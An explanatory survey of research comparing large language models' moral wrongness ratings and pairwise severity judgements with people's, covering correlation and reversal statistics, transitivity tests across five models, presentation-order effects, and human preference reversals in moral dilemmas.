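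Model ratings can also depend on the user's profession. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, had GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate from 0 to 100 how wrong ten kinds of act are, including killing, deceiving and breaking the law. Before each rating, the user discussed their work as a judge, a teacher, a debt collector or one of 17 other professions, without expressing any moral view. Gemini's ratings of killing averaged 99.5 and varied little between professions. Its average rating of breaking the law varied by 21.7 points, and GPT-4.1 mini's varied by 36.2. For some professions, including judges and debt collectors, GPT-4.1 mini rated breaking the law as more wrong than killing.

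"Breaking the law" covers both parking offences and murder, so the model may have used the user's profession to guess which laws were meant. A vignette about one act leaves less to guess. Fourie and colleagues collected no human ratings, and people might also adjust their answers to whoever is asking. But a correlation based on bare prompts describes only that condition, and the model's ratings may differ in the middle of a conversation.

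Both of those models date from 2025. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) covers much newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which answered in October 2026. The models role-played survey respondents and rated the motives behind an act rather than its wrongness. Motives affect how wrong an act seems, but motive ratings can't replace severity ratings.

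### How many pairs does a correlation of 0.95 leave reversed?

A correlation of 0.95 sounds as if people and the model agree about nearly everything. To see what it leaves open, pick two acts at random and ask whether people and the model put them in the same order. If the two sets of ratings are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and the relation between them is a straight line with even scatter), the answer depends only on the correlation *r*:

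P(opposite order) = arccos(*r*)/π

The formula has a geometric explanation. Let *H* be the difference between the two acts in the human ratings and *M* the difference in the model's ratings, both scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Then *M* = *rH* + √(1 − *r*²)*E*, where *E* is random scatter unrelated to *H*. When *H* is plotted against *E*, the pairs of acts form a cloud with equally many points in every direction from its centre. People rate the two acts equally along the line *H* = 0, and the model rates them equally along the line *M* = 0. These lines cross at the centre at an angle of arccos(*r*), and people and the model order the acts differently in the two opposite wedges with this angle. For *r* = 0.95 the angle is 18.2 degrees, so the two wedges take up 36.4 of the 360 degrees and contain about 10% of all pairs.

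The model is most likely to reverse two acts that people rate almost the same, and it hardly ever reverses two that people rate very differently, because the scatter in its ratings is equally large across the whole scale. If the human averages of two acts are *d* standard deviations apart, the chance of a reversal is Φ(−*rd*/√(2(1 − *r*²))), where *r* is the correlation between the model's ratings and the human averages, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

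| Gap between the human averages, in standard deviations | Chance that the model reverses the pair, if *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 2% |

A model whose ratings have a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings would almost never rank a rude remark as worse than a murder. The hard conflicts are between harms of similar severity, where the model's order is close to chance. Judged by the human ratings, a reversal there matters little, because the two harms are almost equally bad. The disagreement is a bigger problem for research on priority, which relies on pairs matched for severity. Two acts with identical human averages would typically differ by about 0.4 standard deviations in the model's ratings, so a pair that is matched for people may not be matched for the model.

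Some reversals come from noise in the human averages. Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split their 727 participants into two halves, and the halves' mean ratings of a scenario differed by an average of 0.23 points on a scale from −4 to 4. A second group of people would therefore reverse some close pairs too, and a fair test would compare the model's reversals with that group's.

The formula can also greatly underestimate the share of reversed pairs, because many test sets mix good acts with bad ones and their ratings form two clusters instead of a bell curve. Schröder's 30 original scenarios contain 16 good acts and 14 bad ones. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of them correlate with people's at 0.99, for which the formula predicts that 4.5% of pairs are reversed. In the averages that Schröder and colleagues published, 21% are reversed. The model and the participants agree on all 224 pairs that combine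 a good act with a bad one, which produces the high correlation. Among the bad acts alone, the correlation is 0.56, and 30 of the 91 pairs are reversed. Among the good acts, the correlation is about −0.1, which is no better than chance.

With around 190 raters per scenario, each human average has a standard error of about 0.13 points, so some of the 30 reversals are too small to mean much. Others are harder to attribute to sampling error. For example, participants rated a politician who spends federal taxes on an extension to his home (−3.09) as worse than someone who executes a squad of surrendering enemy troops (−2.49), while GPT-4o-mini rated the execution as worse (−4.00 against −3.88). Many readers will agree with the model here, since average opinion is not necessarily right.

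### Order, level and spacing

Two sets of ratings can agree in order (they rank the acts the same way), level (their average scores are equal) and spacing (the gaps between acts are in the same proportions). A correlation depends on order and spacing, but not level. The mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between the model's scores and people's, depends on all three. On the new scenarios of 2026, GPT-5 and Qwen both had a correlation of 0.95, but GPT-5's mean squared error was 1.10 and Qwen's was 0.61.

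When a test set contains both good and bad acts, a model's average rating can be close to people's even if its ratings of each kind are not. On Schröder's original scenarios, GPT-4o-mini scored the bad acts 1.1 points lower than people did and the good acts 0.7 points higher. These errors nearly cancelled, so the average gap was only 0.15 points. The same thing may have happened with GPT-5 in 2026, whose ratings were not significantly higher or lower than people's overall despite its large squared error.

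How much of this matters depends on the choice being made. If someone can stop one of two acts and wants to stop the worse one, only the order of the scores matters, provided the chance of success and the number of victims are the same for both. Adding the same amount to every score would not change which act they choose to stop.

Comparing gambles between harms also requires scores with the right spacing. Among Schröder's bad acts, people gave −1.96 to whipping a pony that broke out of its pen, −2.30 to breaking a wounded combatant's hand to get information, and −3.49 to shaking a baby so hard that it suffers brain damage. GPT-4o-mini put the three acts in the same order, with scores of −3.58, −3.94 and −4.00. If an agent must either allow the broken hand or let a coin toss decide between the pony and the baby, the coin toss has an expected score of −2.73 by the human scores, which makes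 it worse than the broken hand. By the model's scores, the coin toss has an expected score of −3.79, which makes it better.

The absolute level of the ratings matters when an attempt to prevent harm may fail, or when the numbers of victims differ, because the calculation then needs a scale with a true zero. Suppose the agent can either stop the whipping of the pony for certain or try to stop the shaking of the baby, with a 70% chance of success. Multiplying each human rating by the chance of success gives 1.96 points of wrongness prevented for the pony and 2.44 for the baby, so the agent should try to save the baby. The model's ratings give 3.58 for the pony and 2.80 for the baby, so on those ratings the agent should help the pony. These figures don't establish that GPT-4o-mini would choose the pony, because it scored the whipping so near the worst end of the scale that it had almost no room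 to score the shaking as much worse.

In the choice formula, a larger β can compensate for scores that are evenly compressed. People's scores for the 14 bad acts span 1.53 points and GPT-4o-mini's span 0.53, so if the model's scores were people's scores evenly compressed, β would have to be about three times as large. But no β can correct uneven spacing or separate acts that the model scored the same. Researchers can avoid the problem of crowded scores by asking a model directly which of two acts is worse, as Wasson and colleagues did with GPT-5.2 and four other models in early 2026.

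## Which of two violations is worse, and do the answers form a ranking?

A judgement about which of two acts is worse covers only those two. To rank a larger set, a researcher has to combine many such judgements, and they may be inconsistent with one another.

### Why a ranking needs transitivity

Suppose someone judges trapping stray cats worse than copying exam answers, and copying exam answers worse than joking with competitors about one's own company. If she also judges trapping worse than joking, her answers are transitive and form a ranking with trapping as the worst. If she judges joking worse than trapping, her answers form a cycle. No set of wrongness scores can reproduce a cycle, because trapping would have to score higher than copying, and copying higher than joking, but trapping lower than joking.

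Someone with these views could not say which of the three acts is the worst, since for each act she thinks another is worse. Economists make a similar point with the money pump. A person who prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* will pay a little for each swap until she has what she started with and less money.

The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that moral intuitions are often intransitive, so we have to give up either transitivity or some strong intuitions. The blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible* replies that moral judgement is too noisy for anyone to tell whether this is true. If one person in a million mistakes a cloud for an alien spaceship, we can't tell from sky-watchers' reports whether one in a billion really sees one. A few cycles in someone's answers could likewise be mistakes. Anyone testing for transitivity therefore has to specify how much inconsistency they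 will allow, and of what kind.

### Three standards for answers that vary

Wasson and colleagues use three standards for the probability that a respondent picks one act over another as worse. Under the weak utility model, the respondent has a single ranking and picks the act ranked worse in every pair at least half the time. The high certainty model raises this minimum to 90%. Under the general random utility model, the respondent has several transitive rankings and draws one at random for each answer, so variation in the answers reflects changing views rather than mistakes.

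The table applies the three standards to five invented respondents who compare the trapping, the copying and the joking.

| Trapping over copying | Copying over joking | Trapping over joking | Weak utility | High certainty | General random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | passes | fails | passes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | passes | fails | fails |
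| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | fails | fails | passes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | fails | fails | fails |

The respondent in the third row leans the right way on every pair, so a single ranking fits her answers, but no mixture of rankings does. If she ranks the trapping above the copying in 90% of draws, and the copying above the joking in 90%, both must hold together in at least 80%. In all of those draws the trapping also ranks above the joking, so she should pick it over the joking at least 80% of the time, and she does so only 60% of the time. In general, writing P(*x*, *y*) for the probability of picking *x* over *y*, a mixture of rankings requires

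P(*x*, *y*) + P(*y*, *z*) − P(*x*, *z*) ≤ 1

for every three acts in every order.

In the fourth row, the majority answers form a cycle, but a mixture of rankings still fits them. The respondent could rank the acts as trapping, copying, joking in 40% of draws, and use each of three other orders in 20%: joking, trapping, copying; copying, joking, trapping; and joking, copying, trapping. Majority votes can form a cycle in the same way even when every voter has a consistent ranking.

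The standard a language model should meet depends on its use. According to Wasson and colleagues, Haas and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model with many different users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments, which fits the general random utility model. The high certainty model is the more natural standard for a language model that applies a fixed protocol in a high-stakes setting.

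### How five models did

The five models were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Wasson and colleagues sorted 42 vignettes into six blocks of decreasing severity. Block 1 includes the professor and the boy with the traps, and block 6 includes a mayor who says that the neighbouring town is much better than his own. Each block has one act of each of the seven kinds, which makes 21 pairs. Five models, six blocks and two presentation orders give 60 sets of 21 probabilities, 12 per model.

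| Model | Sets that pass weak utility | Sets that pass high certainty | Sets that pass general random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

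GPT-5.2 did best and was the only model that often applied its ranking decisively. DeepSeek had a ranking almost as often, but its preferences were never strong enough on every pair to meet the 90% requirement. The low figures for the general random utility model give little support to the idea that models draw on several coherent moral outlooks.

The weak utility model is a demanding test, and a pass rate of 60% is far above chance. There are about 2.1 million ways to answer 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24%, form a ranking. If a coin toss decided every pair, probably none of the 60 sets would pass. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 had a cycle in only one of the 35 groups of three among the seven acts, so changing a single answer would have produced a ranking.

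Some cycles persisted when the presentation order changed, though, so position in the prompt doesn't easily explain them. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both produced a cycle on block 2 in both orders, and it always involved the same three acts: a staff member talks loudly over the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a retired general says publicly that he would never buy an American product.

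### What happened when the acts changed places

Swapping Situation 1 and Situation 2 changes neither act, so procedure invariance requires the verdict to stay the same. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, the swap changed the ranking or the list of cycles. In 8 of the 30, it changed whether the set passed the weak utility model.

The figure of 26 combines small changes with near-total reversals. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek produced a ranking in both orders for nine blocks between them, and comparing the published rankings shows that the swap reversed at most three of the 21 pairs in any of these blocks. Grok, Gemini and Llama did so for five blocks, and the swap reversed between 17 and 20 of the 21 pairs in each. When a verdict reverses with the order, the model has chosen the act in the same position both times, so position largely determined which act these three models judged worse.

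Grok's answers for block 4 show how far this can go.

| Act in block 4 | Human rating | Grok's rank, original order | Grok's rank, swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerving a car to run over a squirrel | 3.2 | 1 | 6 |
| Eating pizza off a dead body at a morgue | 3.2 | 2 | 7 |
| Cancelling a blind date on seeing the woman | 3.0 | 6 | 1 |
| Cheating strangers at cards | 2.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Telling a girlfriend that she must convert | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
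| Coming home late against a strict curfew | 2.3 | 5 | 2 |
| Sponsoring a bake sale for a husband's rival team | 1.9 | 7 | 3 |

People rated the squirrel and the morgue equally, which leaves 20 pairs with a human order. Grok's ranking matches that order on 16 pairs in the original presentation and on 6 in the swapped presentation. A random ranking would match about 10. A researcher who used only one presentation could have concluded either that Grok's severity judgements mostly match people's or that they are mostly the reverse.

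Both of these rankings are transitive, and the swapped one also passes the general random utility model. In block 1, Grok's only set to meet the 90% requirement ranked an ambassador's jokes about Americans as the worst act and a man who stops his wife from leaving home as the least bad. The other presentation order reversed 20 of those 21 verdicts. Position alone can produce a perfect ranking. If a researcher lists seven acts in a fixed sequence and always shows the earlier act first, a model that always answers "1" will return that sequence as its ranking, with complete certainty.

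Passing a transitivity test is therefore weak evidence about how a model reaches its verdicts. Wasson and colleagues explain this using Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them in response to the considerations that make them appropriate. A model that weighs acts by how wrong they are must give at least roughly transitive answers, so persistent cycles are evidence against moral competence. But a model that gives transitive answers may still lack moral competence, as Grok's two rankings suggest.

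### How averaging creates a ranking

Studies often average a model's answers over items and presentation orders before analysing them. Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities that each language model gave for each pair of kinds of violation. With these averages, four of the five language models passed the tests of both the weak utility model and the general random utility model. Only Llama failed, with 11 cycles. The other four produced very similar rankings, all with physical care first and loyalty last, and the rankings of GPT-5.2 and Gemini were identical. Yet before averaging, Gemini had not passed the test of the general random utility model on any of its 12 sets.

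An example with three kinds of violation shows how this can happen.

| | Care over fairness | Fairness over loyalty | Care over loyalty | Majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | a cycle |
| Another block | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | a cycle in the other direction |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | care, fairness, loyalty |

Neither block has a ranking or fits a mixture of rankings, but their average has a ranking and fits a mixture. Opposite errors cancel in the average, which leaves probabilities near 0.5, and a mixture of rankings can easily produce those. The probabilities allowed by the general random utility model form a convex set, so averaging blocks that fit the model always gives a result that fits, but averaging blocks that don't fit can also give one that does.

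The weak utility model has no such guarantee. In an example from the paper, one set of probabilities for *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *x* over *z* is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives the ranking *x*, *y*, *z*. A second set, 0.2, 0.9 and 0, gives *y*, *z*, *x*. Averaging the two sets gives 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which is a cycle because *x* ranks above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*.

Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artefact and write that it matched none of the separate sets. But in their results, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave for block 4 in both orders. This model's rankings were fairly stable, so the average is a reasonable summary of them.

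Averaging over presentation orders is also easier to defend than averaging over blocks. If a model picks the squirrel over the curfew with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, 0.6 is a sensible estimate of its leaning with the effect of position averaged out. Averaging over blocks combines verdicts about different acts, so the result describes which kinds of act a model tends to call worse across the whole collection. A user who asks Grok about two particular acts in one order may well get the opposite verdict.

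### Severity or kind?

The models mostly put the acts that people rate as more severe first, as one would expect when the prompt asks which act is worse. Averaged over the six blocks, the human ratings of the same vignettes are 3.15 for physical care, 3.13 for sanctity, 3.00 for emotional care, 2.97 for fairness, 2.65 for liberty, 2.50 for authority and 2.10 for loyalty. The ranking that GPT-5.2 and Gemini share agrees with this order on 18 of 21 pairs. The averaged rankings, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, may therefore reflect the severity of the acts rather than a list of moral priorities.

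The three disagreements are all about how liberty, fairness and emotional care rank against each other. The models put liberty above the other two and fairness above emotional care, but people did not. This fits the earlier finding that models score violations of liberty as more severe than people do.

The violations in each block are only roughly equal in severity. Wasson and colleagues mention differences of up to about one point within a block, but the gap in block 3 is 1.4 points between the runner who takes a shortcut (3.4) and the employee who jokes with competitors (2.0). Physical-care violations score higher than loyalty violations in every block, by between 0.8 and 1.3 points. A model would therefore put physical care above loyalty every time, whether it judged purely by severity or gave physical care some extra importance. This ambiguity doesn't affect the transitivity tests, which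 only check whether some ranking exists. If anything, the uneven severity makes those tests easier to pass, because acts that differ clearly are easier to put in order.

The severity ratings also came from people, and nobody checked whether the five models would have rated the acts the same way. Even if the acts were perfectly matched in severity, the experiment would not measure priority, because the models were asked only which situation is worse. They ran with reasoning switched off, and reasoning might remove some of the cycles or the dependence on position.

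### Are people more consistent?

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues tested the same three models of transitive choice on 28 people. Everyone's answers were consistent with both the weak utility model and the general random utility model. The strict version, which allows very little error, performed poorly, and a statistical comparison favoured the view that people's preferences are uncertain but transitive. In a doctoral thesis supervised by Regenwetter, *Testing transitivity using inequality-constrained inference* (2024), Yu Huang concludes, slightly more cautiously, that people's moral preferences "largely satisfy transitivity".

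The tests differ in ways that favour people, so comparing 28 out of 28 people with 36 out of 60 sets can overstate how much more consistent people are than models. A researcher has to estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated answers, so the test allows for sampling error. Someone with no preference between two acts has a 41% chance of picking the first one nine times or fewer in 20 repetitions, so a count of nine is weak evidence that her true probability is below one half. A person therefore fails only if her answers provide enough evidence against transitivity. The models' probabilities are exact, so a set fails if even one probability is 0.49 where the ranking requires at least 0.50.

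The human answers also appear to have been pooled more, since Wasson and colleagues cite the study as an example of research that aggregates answers across items, conditions or blocks. The models' averaged answers would therefore be a closer comparison. With those answers, four of the five language models pass the weak utility and general random utility models and none passes the high certainty model, much the same pattern as in people. Most of the 28 people also judged physical-care violations the worst and loyalty violations the least bad.

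This doesn't establish that people are as inconsistent as Grok. People might pass on each block separately, which the models did not. People's moral judgements also shift with the order in which they read scenarios, and Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether order affects models more than people.

### Estimating severity from comparisons

Testing whether one person's judgements are transitive requires many answers from that person. When thousands of people each give only a few answers, researchers can instead assume that a ranking exists and estimate it. Blumenau and Lauderdale did this in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations When Comparing Moral Violations*, using 74 of the moral foundations vignettes, some lightly edited. They showed 1,598 British and 2,375 American adults six random pairs each and asked which act in each pair was more wrong,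 or whether the two were about the same.

Their analysis uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every act *j* a single severity αⱼ. Leaving aside the "about the same" answers, the probability that someone judges act *j* worse than act *k* is

P(*j* worse than *k*) = σ(αⱼ − αₖ)

where σ is the same logistic function as in the formula for prevention choices. If three acts have severities of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, people pick the most severe act over the middle one 65% of the time and over the mildest one 77% of the time. The model estimates the severities that best fit all the comparisons together, so it can rank acts that no respondent ever saw side by side.

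A Bradley–Terry model gives every act one number, so it always returns a ranking, even if the answers contain none. For example, the last respondent in the table of invented respondents has probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20, which form a cycle. Fitted to her answers, the model ranks trapping first, copying second and joking third. It predicts that she picks the trapping over the joking 57% of the time, but she does so only 20% of the time. Researchers should therefore check how well the model reproduces the individual comparisons before trusting its ranking.

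Blumenau and Lauderdale split each act's severity into the average for its kind of violation and a remainder specific to the act. In both Britain and the United States, violations of care, fairness and sanctity were worse on average than violations of authority and loyalty. But the kind of violation explained only 38% of the variation in severity among British respondents and 31% among Americans. Most of the variation came from differences between particular acts. This may also be why the models' rankings of the seven kinds changed so much from block to block, since each block had only one act of each kind.

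People on the left and right ranked the acts almost identically. The two groups' severities correlated at 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States, and at 0.82 even between strong liberals and strong conservatives in the United States. Blumenau and Lauderdale then had 2,321 other Americans compare general statements from a standard moral foundations questionnaire, such as whether respect for authority is something all children need to learn. The correlation between left and right fell to 0.37, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.68. Conservatives endorsed authority and loyalty in the abstract, but when comparing specific acts they still judged violations of care to be worse than disobedience or disloyalty.

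A respondent's list of principles is therefore a poor guide to how they compare actual violations. A study that asks models to rank "loyalty" against "fairness" in general may have the same problem. The averages for each kind of violation also don't show how much weight people give that kind in general, because they measure only how severe people found these particular acts.

### Consistency among competing principles

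In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) tested whether models are consistent when general principles conflict. He asked 39 models from October 2024 to rate five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and another was that it is acceptable to put a few people at some risk to save many lives. Each model first answered freely for one round, then went through 160 rounds in which it had to choose from a list of 100 complete sets of answers.

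Each list was based on a 12-point limit on how far a model could move its five answers from a starting corner of the scale, such as "strongly disagree" with everything. Each step used two points for one of the answers and one point for any of the others. The two-point statement and the starting corner changed from round to round. Because the lists overlapped, a model's choices could contradict each other. For example, it might choose one set of answers when a second was within the limit, and later choose the second when the first was within the limit. Economists have proved that choices free of such contradictions, including longer loops through three or more sets of answers, are exactly those that someone with a stable ordering of the options could make.

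Seror measured how close each model came to this standard and compared its score with those of 1,000 simulations that picked from the same lists at random. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95% of their simulations, and every provider had at least one model among the seven. He concluded that these models behaved as if guided by approximately stable moral preferences.

The two studies set very different standards, which makes this result sound like more structure than the transitivity tests found. Seror tested only whether a model was more consistent than random choice, and 32 of the 39 models were not clearly so. About two would have passed by luck. Compared with chance, the answers Wasson and colleagues collected contain far more structure, since 36 of their 60 sets formed a ranking and random answers would have produced almost none. Position accounts for some of that structure.

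The models that passed were also far from fully consistent, with scores as low as 0.333 on an index where 1 means no contradictions. Seror points out that the limited lists may have hidden a model's preferred answers and lowered its score. Some other models had no visible preferences. Several picked "Option 1" in every constrained round, and one added a note that its choice was random.

For the seven models that passed, he also estimated the answers each would ideally give. Almost all were close to the middle of the scale, which he interprets as a largely neutral moral stance. But choosing at random from lists on all sides of the scale would probably give similar estimates. One of the models, a small Llama, had strongly disagreed with all five statements when it could answer freely, yet its estimated ideal answers were between 2.2 and 2.8. It is hard to tell whether the estimates correct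 for an overcautious first answer, as he suggests, or reflect noise in the later choices.

People did better on a related test. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked participants how many civilians should be sacrificed to save soldiers in a war. The numbers varied across 21 scenarios, and each participant answered every scenario twice, once with both groups unwilling to take part and once with one group willing. They concluded that the judgements were rational and coherent and struck a balance between the conflicting values. Their question comes closer to measuring priority than any comparison of two vignettes, because participants had to decide how much of one harm to accept to prevent another.

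## When people's ratings and choices disagree

The comparisons so far have used people's ratings as the standard for models, which assumes that people order harms the same way however they are asked. Psychologists have tested this assumption and found that it often fails. How someone orders two actions can depend on whether she sees them together or separately, and on whether she scores them, picks one or fills in a number. The order can also change when she is asked what she would do rather than what is right.

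### Killing one person to save five or a hundred

*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) tested procedure invariance in six studies with 719 people. The studies used dilemmas in which someone kills one person to save others. In one version he kills directly and gruesomely, and saves many people. In the other he kills indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, and saves only a few. The team's poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, describes several experiments that used six pairs of dilemmas. In most of these experiments, the direct killing saved 100 people and the indirect killing saved five.

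The first reversal came from showing people both versions of a killing instead of one. Of 305 participants, some rated only the direct killings, some rated only the indirect ones, and some rated both versions of each pair on the same page, with a higher score meaning that the action was more right. People who saw one version gave the direct killings an average of 0.13 and the indirect killings 1.32. People who saw both gave the direct killings 0.59 and the indirect killings 0.50. The change between the two ways of asking was statistically significant, but a difference of 0.09 is tiny when individual scores have a standard deviation of nearly three points. Seeing both versions clearly removed the preference for the indirect killing, but these figures are much weaker evidence that people came to prefer the direct one.

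For the second and third reversals, the team used a matching task, which leaves out one of the two numbers and asks for the value that would make the actions equally right. Suppose the number saved by the direct killing is missing and a participant writes 40. She thinks a direct killing that saves 40 people is as right as an indirect one that saves five, so she ought to think a direct killing that saves 100 is more right than the indirect one. Participants who did the matching task favoured the direct killing in 92% of pairs, compared with 60% for participants who chose which action was more right. In a separate experiment, the figures were 93% for matching and 53% for ratings.

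Most choices already favoured the direct killing, so the majority view didn't reverse here, but many individuals must have changed sides. When 134 students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, they favoured the direct killing in 53% of pairs when choosing or rating and in 86% when matching, so they changed sides on at least about a third of the pairs.

A yes/no question had a similar problem. When asked whether it was right to kill one person directly to save 50, participants said yes in an average of 4.0 of the six dilemmas. Others named the smallest number of lives saved that would make the killing right, and their answers implied a yes in an average of 5.6 of the six. In *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) asked people how strongly they believed that each killing was forbidden, permissible or required, and also found that answers depended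 on the task.

Matching may not be the best guide to what people think. Someone who gives the task little thought may copy the number shown for the other action. Suppose the direct killing would save 100 people and the indirect one would save five. If she writes that the direct killing needs to save five, or that the indirect one needs to save 100, she counts as favouring the direct killing. The task also assumes that some number would make the two actions equal, which a person with a strict rule against direct killing would deny.

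### Survival or relief from symptoms

In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) repeated the test with a more realistic conflict. They described nine pairs of programmes for patients with Celestroma, an invented cancer. One programme in each pair saved a larger share of patients, and the other relieved a symptom such as eczema, chronic depression or painful mouth sores. Participants either chose which programme was more ethical to fund, rated how ethical it was to fund each one from −4 to 4, or filled in the survival rate that would make the two equally ethical.

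| Share of pairs in which people favoured the option that saves more lives | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killings, different people choosing and matching | 60% | | 92% |
| Killings, different people rating and matching | | 53% | 93% |
| Killings, same people two weeks apart | 54% | 52% | 86% |
| Cancer programmes, different people | 57% | 62% | 85% |
| Cancer programmes, same people two weeks apart | 46% | 42% | 59% |

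Choices and ratings agree closely in this table. The studies of the cancer programmes were large enough to rule out big differences between choices and ratings, but not small or moderate ones. Ratings and forced choices can therefore rank two options the same way, provided that people see both options and answer the same question about them. Lemli and Landy point out that studies reporting a conflict between ratings and choices have usually asked people to rate the options one at a time but shown them the options together when they chose.

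The last row is the only one in which the average crosses 50%. The participants in that row were 138 students. Their choices and ratings leaned towards relieving symptoms, but their matching answers leaned towards survival. Averaged over the nine pairs, 29% of their answers switched in this direction and 17% switched the other way, so they contradicted themselves about 45% of the time. If their answers in the two sessions had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 51%. Nobody did the same task twice, so it is impossible to say how much of the inconsistency came from the change of task and how much from opinions that shift within two weeks. Only the difference between 29% and 17% is clear evidence that the task mattered.

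In another study, 126 people rated the programmes on a nine-point scale, either side by side or one after another. Those who saw the eczema pair side by side gave an average of 6.73 to the programme that saved more lives and 5.27 to the one that cleared up the eczema. Those who saw them one after another gave 5.88 and 5.86. The other pairs showed much the same pattern, in which seeing the programmes side by side produced a preference but did not reverse one. It made no difference whether the patients' suffering came from the disease or was a side effect of the treatment, although many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

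Many participants in both online studies were excluded because they failed a simple check, in which one programme was better in both respects. Only 149 of 251 people passed in the first study and 126 of 249 in the last. Including those who failed didn't materially change the results of the last study, and the students' results give some support to those of the first.

### Seeing one option or two

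Some facts are hard to evaluate without a comparison. A treatment that saves 80% of patients could be excellent or mediocre, depending on what else is available, while painful mouth sores sound bad on their own. The psychologist Christopher Hsee's evaluability hypothesis uses this difference to explain reversals between joint and separate evaluation. It predicts that numbers will matter more when people see the options together.

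Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, found a similar effect on moral rules. He describes an experiment by Ritov and Baron in which opening a dam would save 20 species of fish upstream and kill two species downstream. People who held a protected value against killing fish, meaning that they thought it was wrong however great the benefit, were less willing to open the dam, and some would not sacrifice one species to save 20. Bartels asked people about policies that either did some harm to prevent a greater one or allowed the greater harm to happen. When participants saw only one policy, their approval of doing harm depended on the moral rules they endorsed and on how much they relied on intuition. When they saw both policies, their approval depended on the total amount of harm, and whether the harm was done or allowed had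 no detectable influence.

Someone with a protected value may refuse every trade-off when she sees a single policy, yet accept a trade-off when she also sees the alternative. Her refusal resembles lexical priority, but a rule with lexical priority should take precedence however many policies she sees.

Comparing options side by side doesn't always make people choose by the number of lives saved, however. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) used two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway train is about to kill several people. In one, a switch diverts the train onto a track where it kills a bystander. In the other, a switch drops a person from a footbridge into the train's path, and his body stops it. Most people who consider the cases separately would divert the train but not drop the person. A common explanation is that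 they accept a death as a side effect of saving others but not as a means of doing so.

Participants who saw the two cases together tended to abandon this distinction and judge both cases the same way. Some came to favour acting in both, because it saves more lives, and others rejected acting in either, because it causes harm. An average can hide this split. If half of a group fully approves of dropping the person and half fully rejects it, the average falls in the middle of the scale, even though nobody in the group holds that view.

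### The most important feature

Evaluability doesn't explain why choosing and matching give different results, because people see both options in both tasks. The most popular explanation is still the prominence hypothesis, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) proposed in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. According to this hypothesis, the more important of two features has more influence when people choose than when they match. Someone who thinks that safety matters more than price may choose the safer of two cars. But if she has to fill in the price that would make the cars equally attractive, she has to work out what the extra safety is worth, and her answer may imply that she should buy the cheaper car.

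*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes the effect to the purpose of the task. Choosing requires people to find a difference between the options, and the most important feature is a convenient place to look, whereas matching requires them to make the options equal. According to *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, ratings fall between the two, so choices and ratings may not agree as closely elsewhere as they do in the moral studies.

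The hypothesis is hard to test on moral conflicts because it is often unclear which feature is more important. If survival matters most in cancer treatment, then under the hypothesis people should favour survival more often when they choose than when they match. Lemli and Landy found the opposite. Their results fit the hypothesis only if suffering is the prominent feature, perhaps because it arouses stronger feelings, and they acknowledge that one could argue for either feature. They propose instead that people use shortcuts when they choose, rate or see options in sequence, and weigh the features against each other when they match or compare options side by side. But this distinction doesn't fully separate the two groups of tasks, because the participants who chose or rated in their first study also saw both programmes together.

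One shortcut is to compare the options on the most important feature and ignore the rest unless there is a tie. A person who does this will make the same choices as someone whose values give that feature lexical priority. But she may do it to save effort, and she may readily trade off the same two features when a task makes her think about amounts.

### What people say is acceptable and what they would do

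These participants judged which action or programme was morally better, but they did not have to prevent anything. The reversals show that a comparison of severity can depend on how researchers ask for it. They don't show whether people would act on their judgement.

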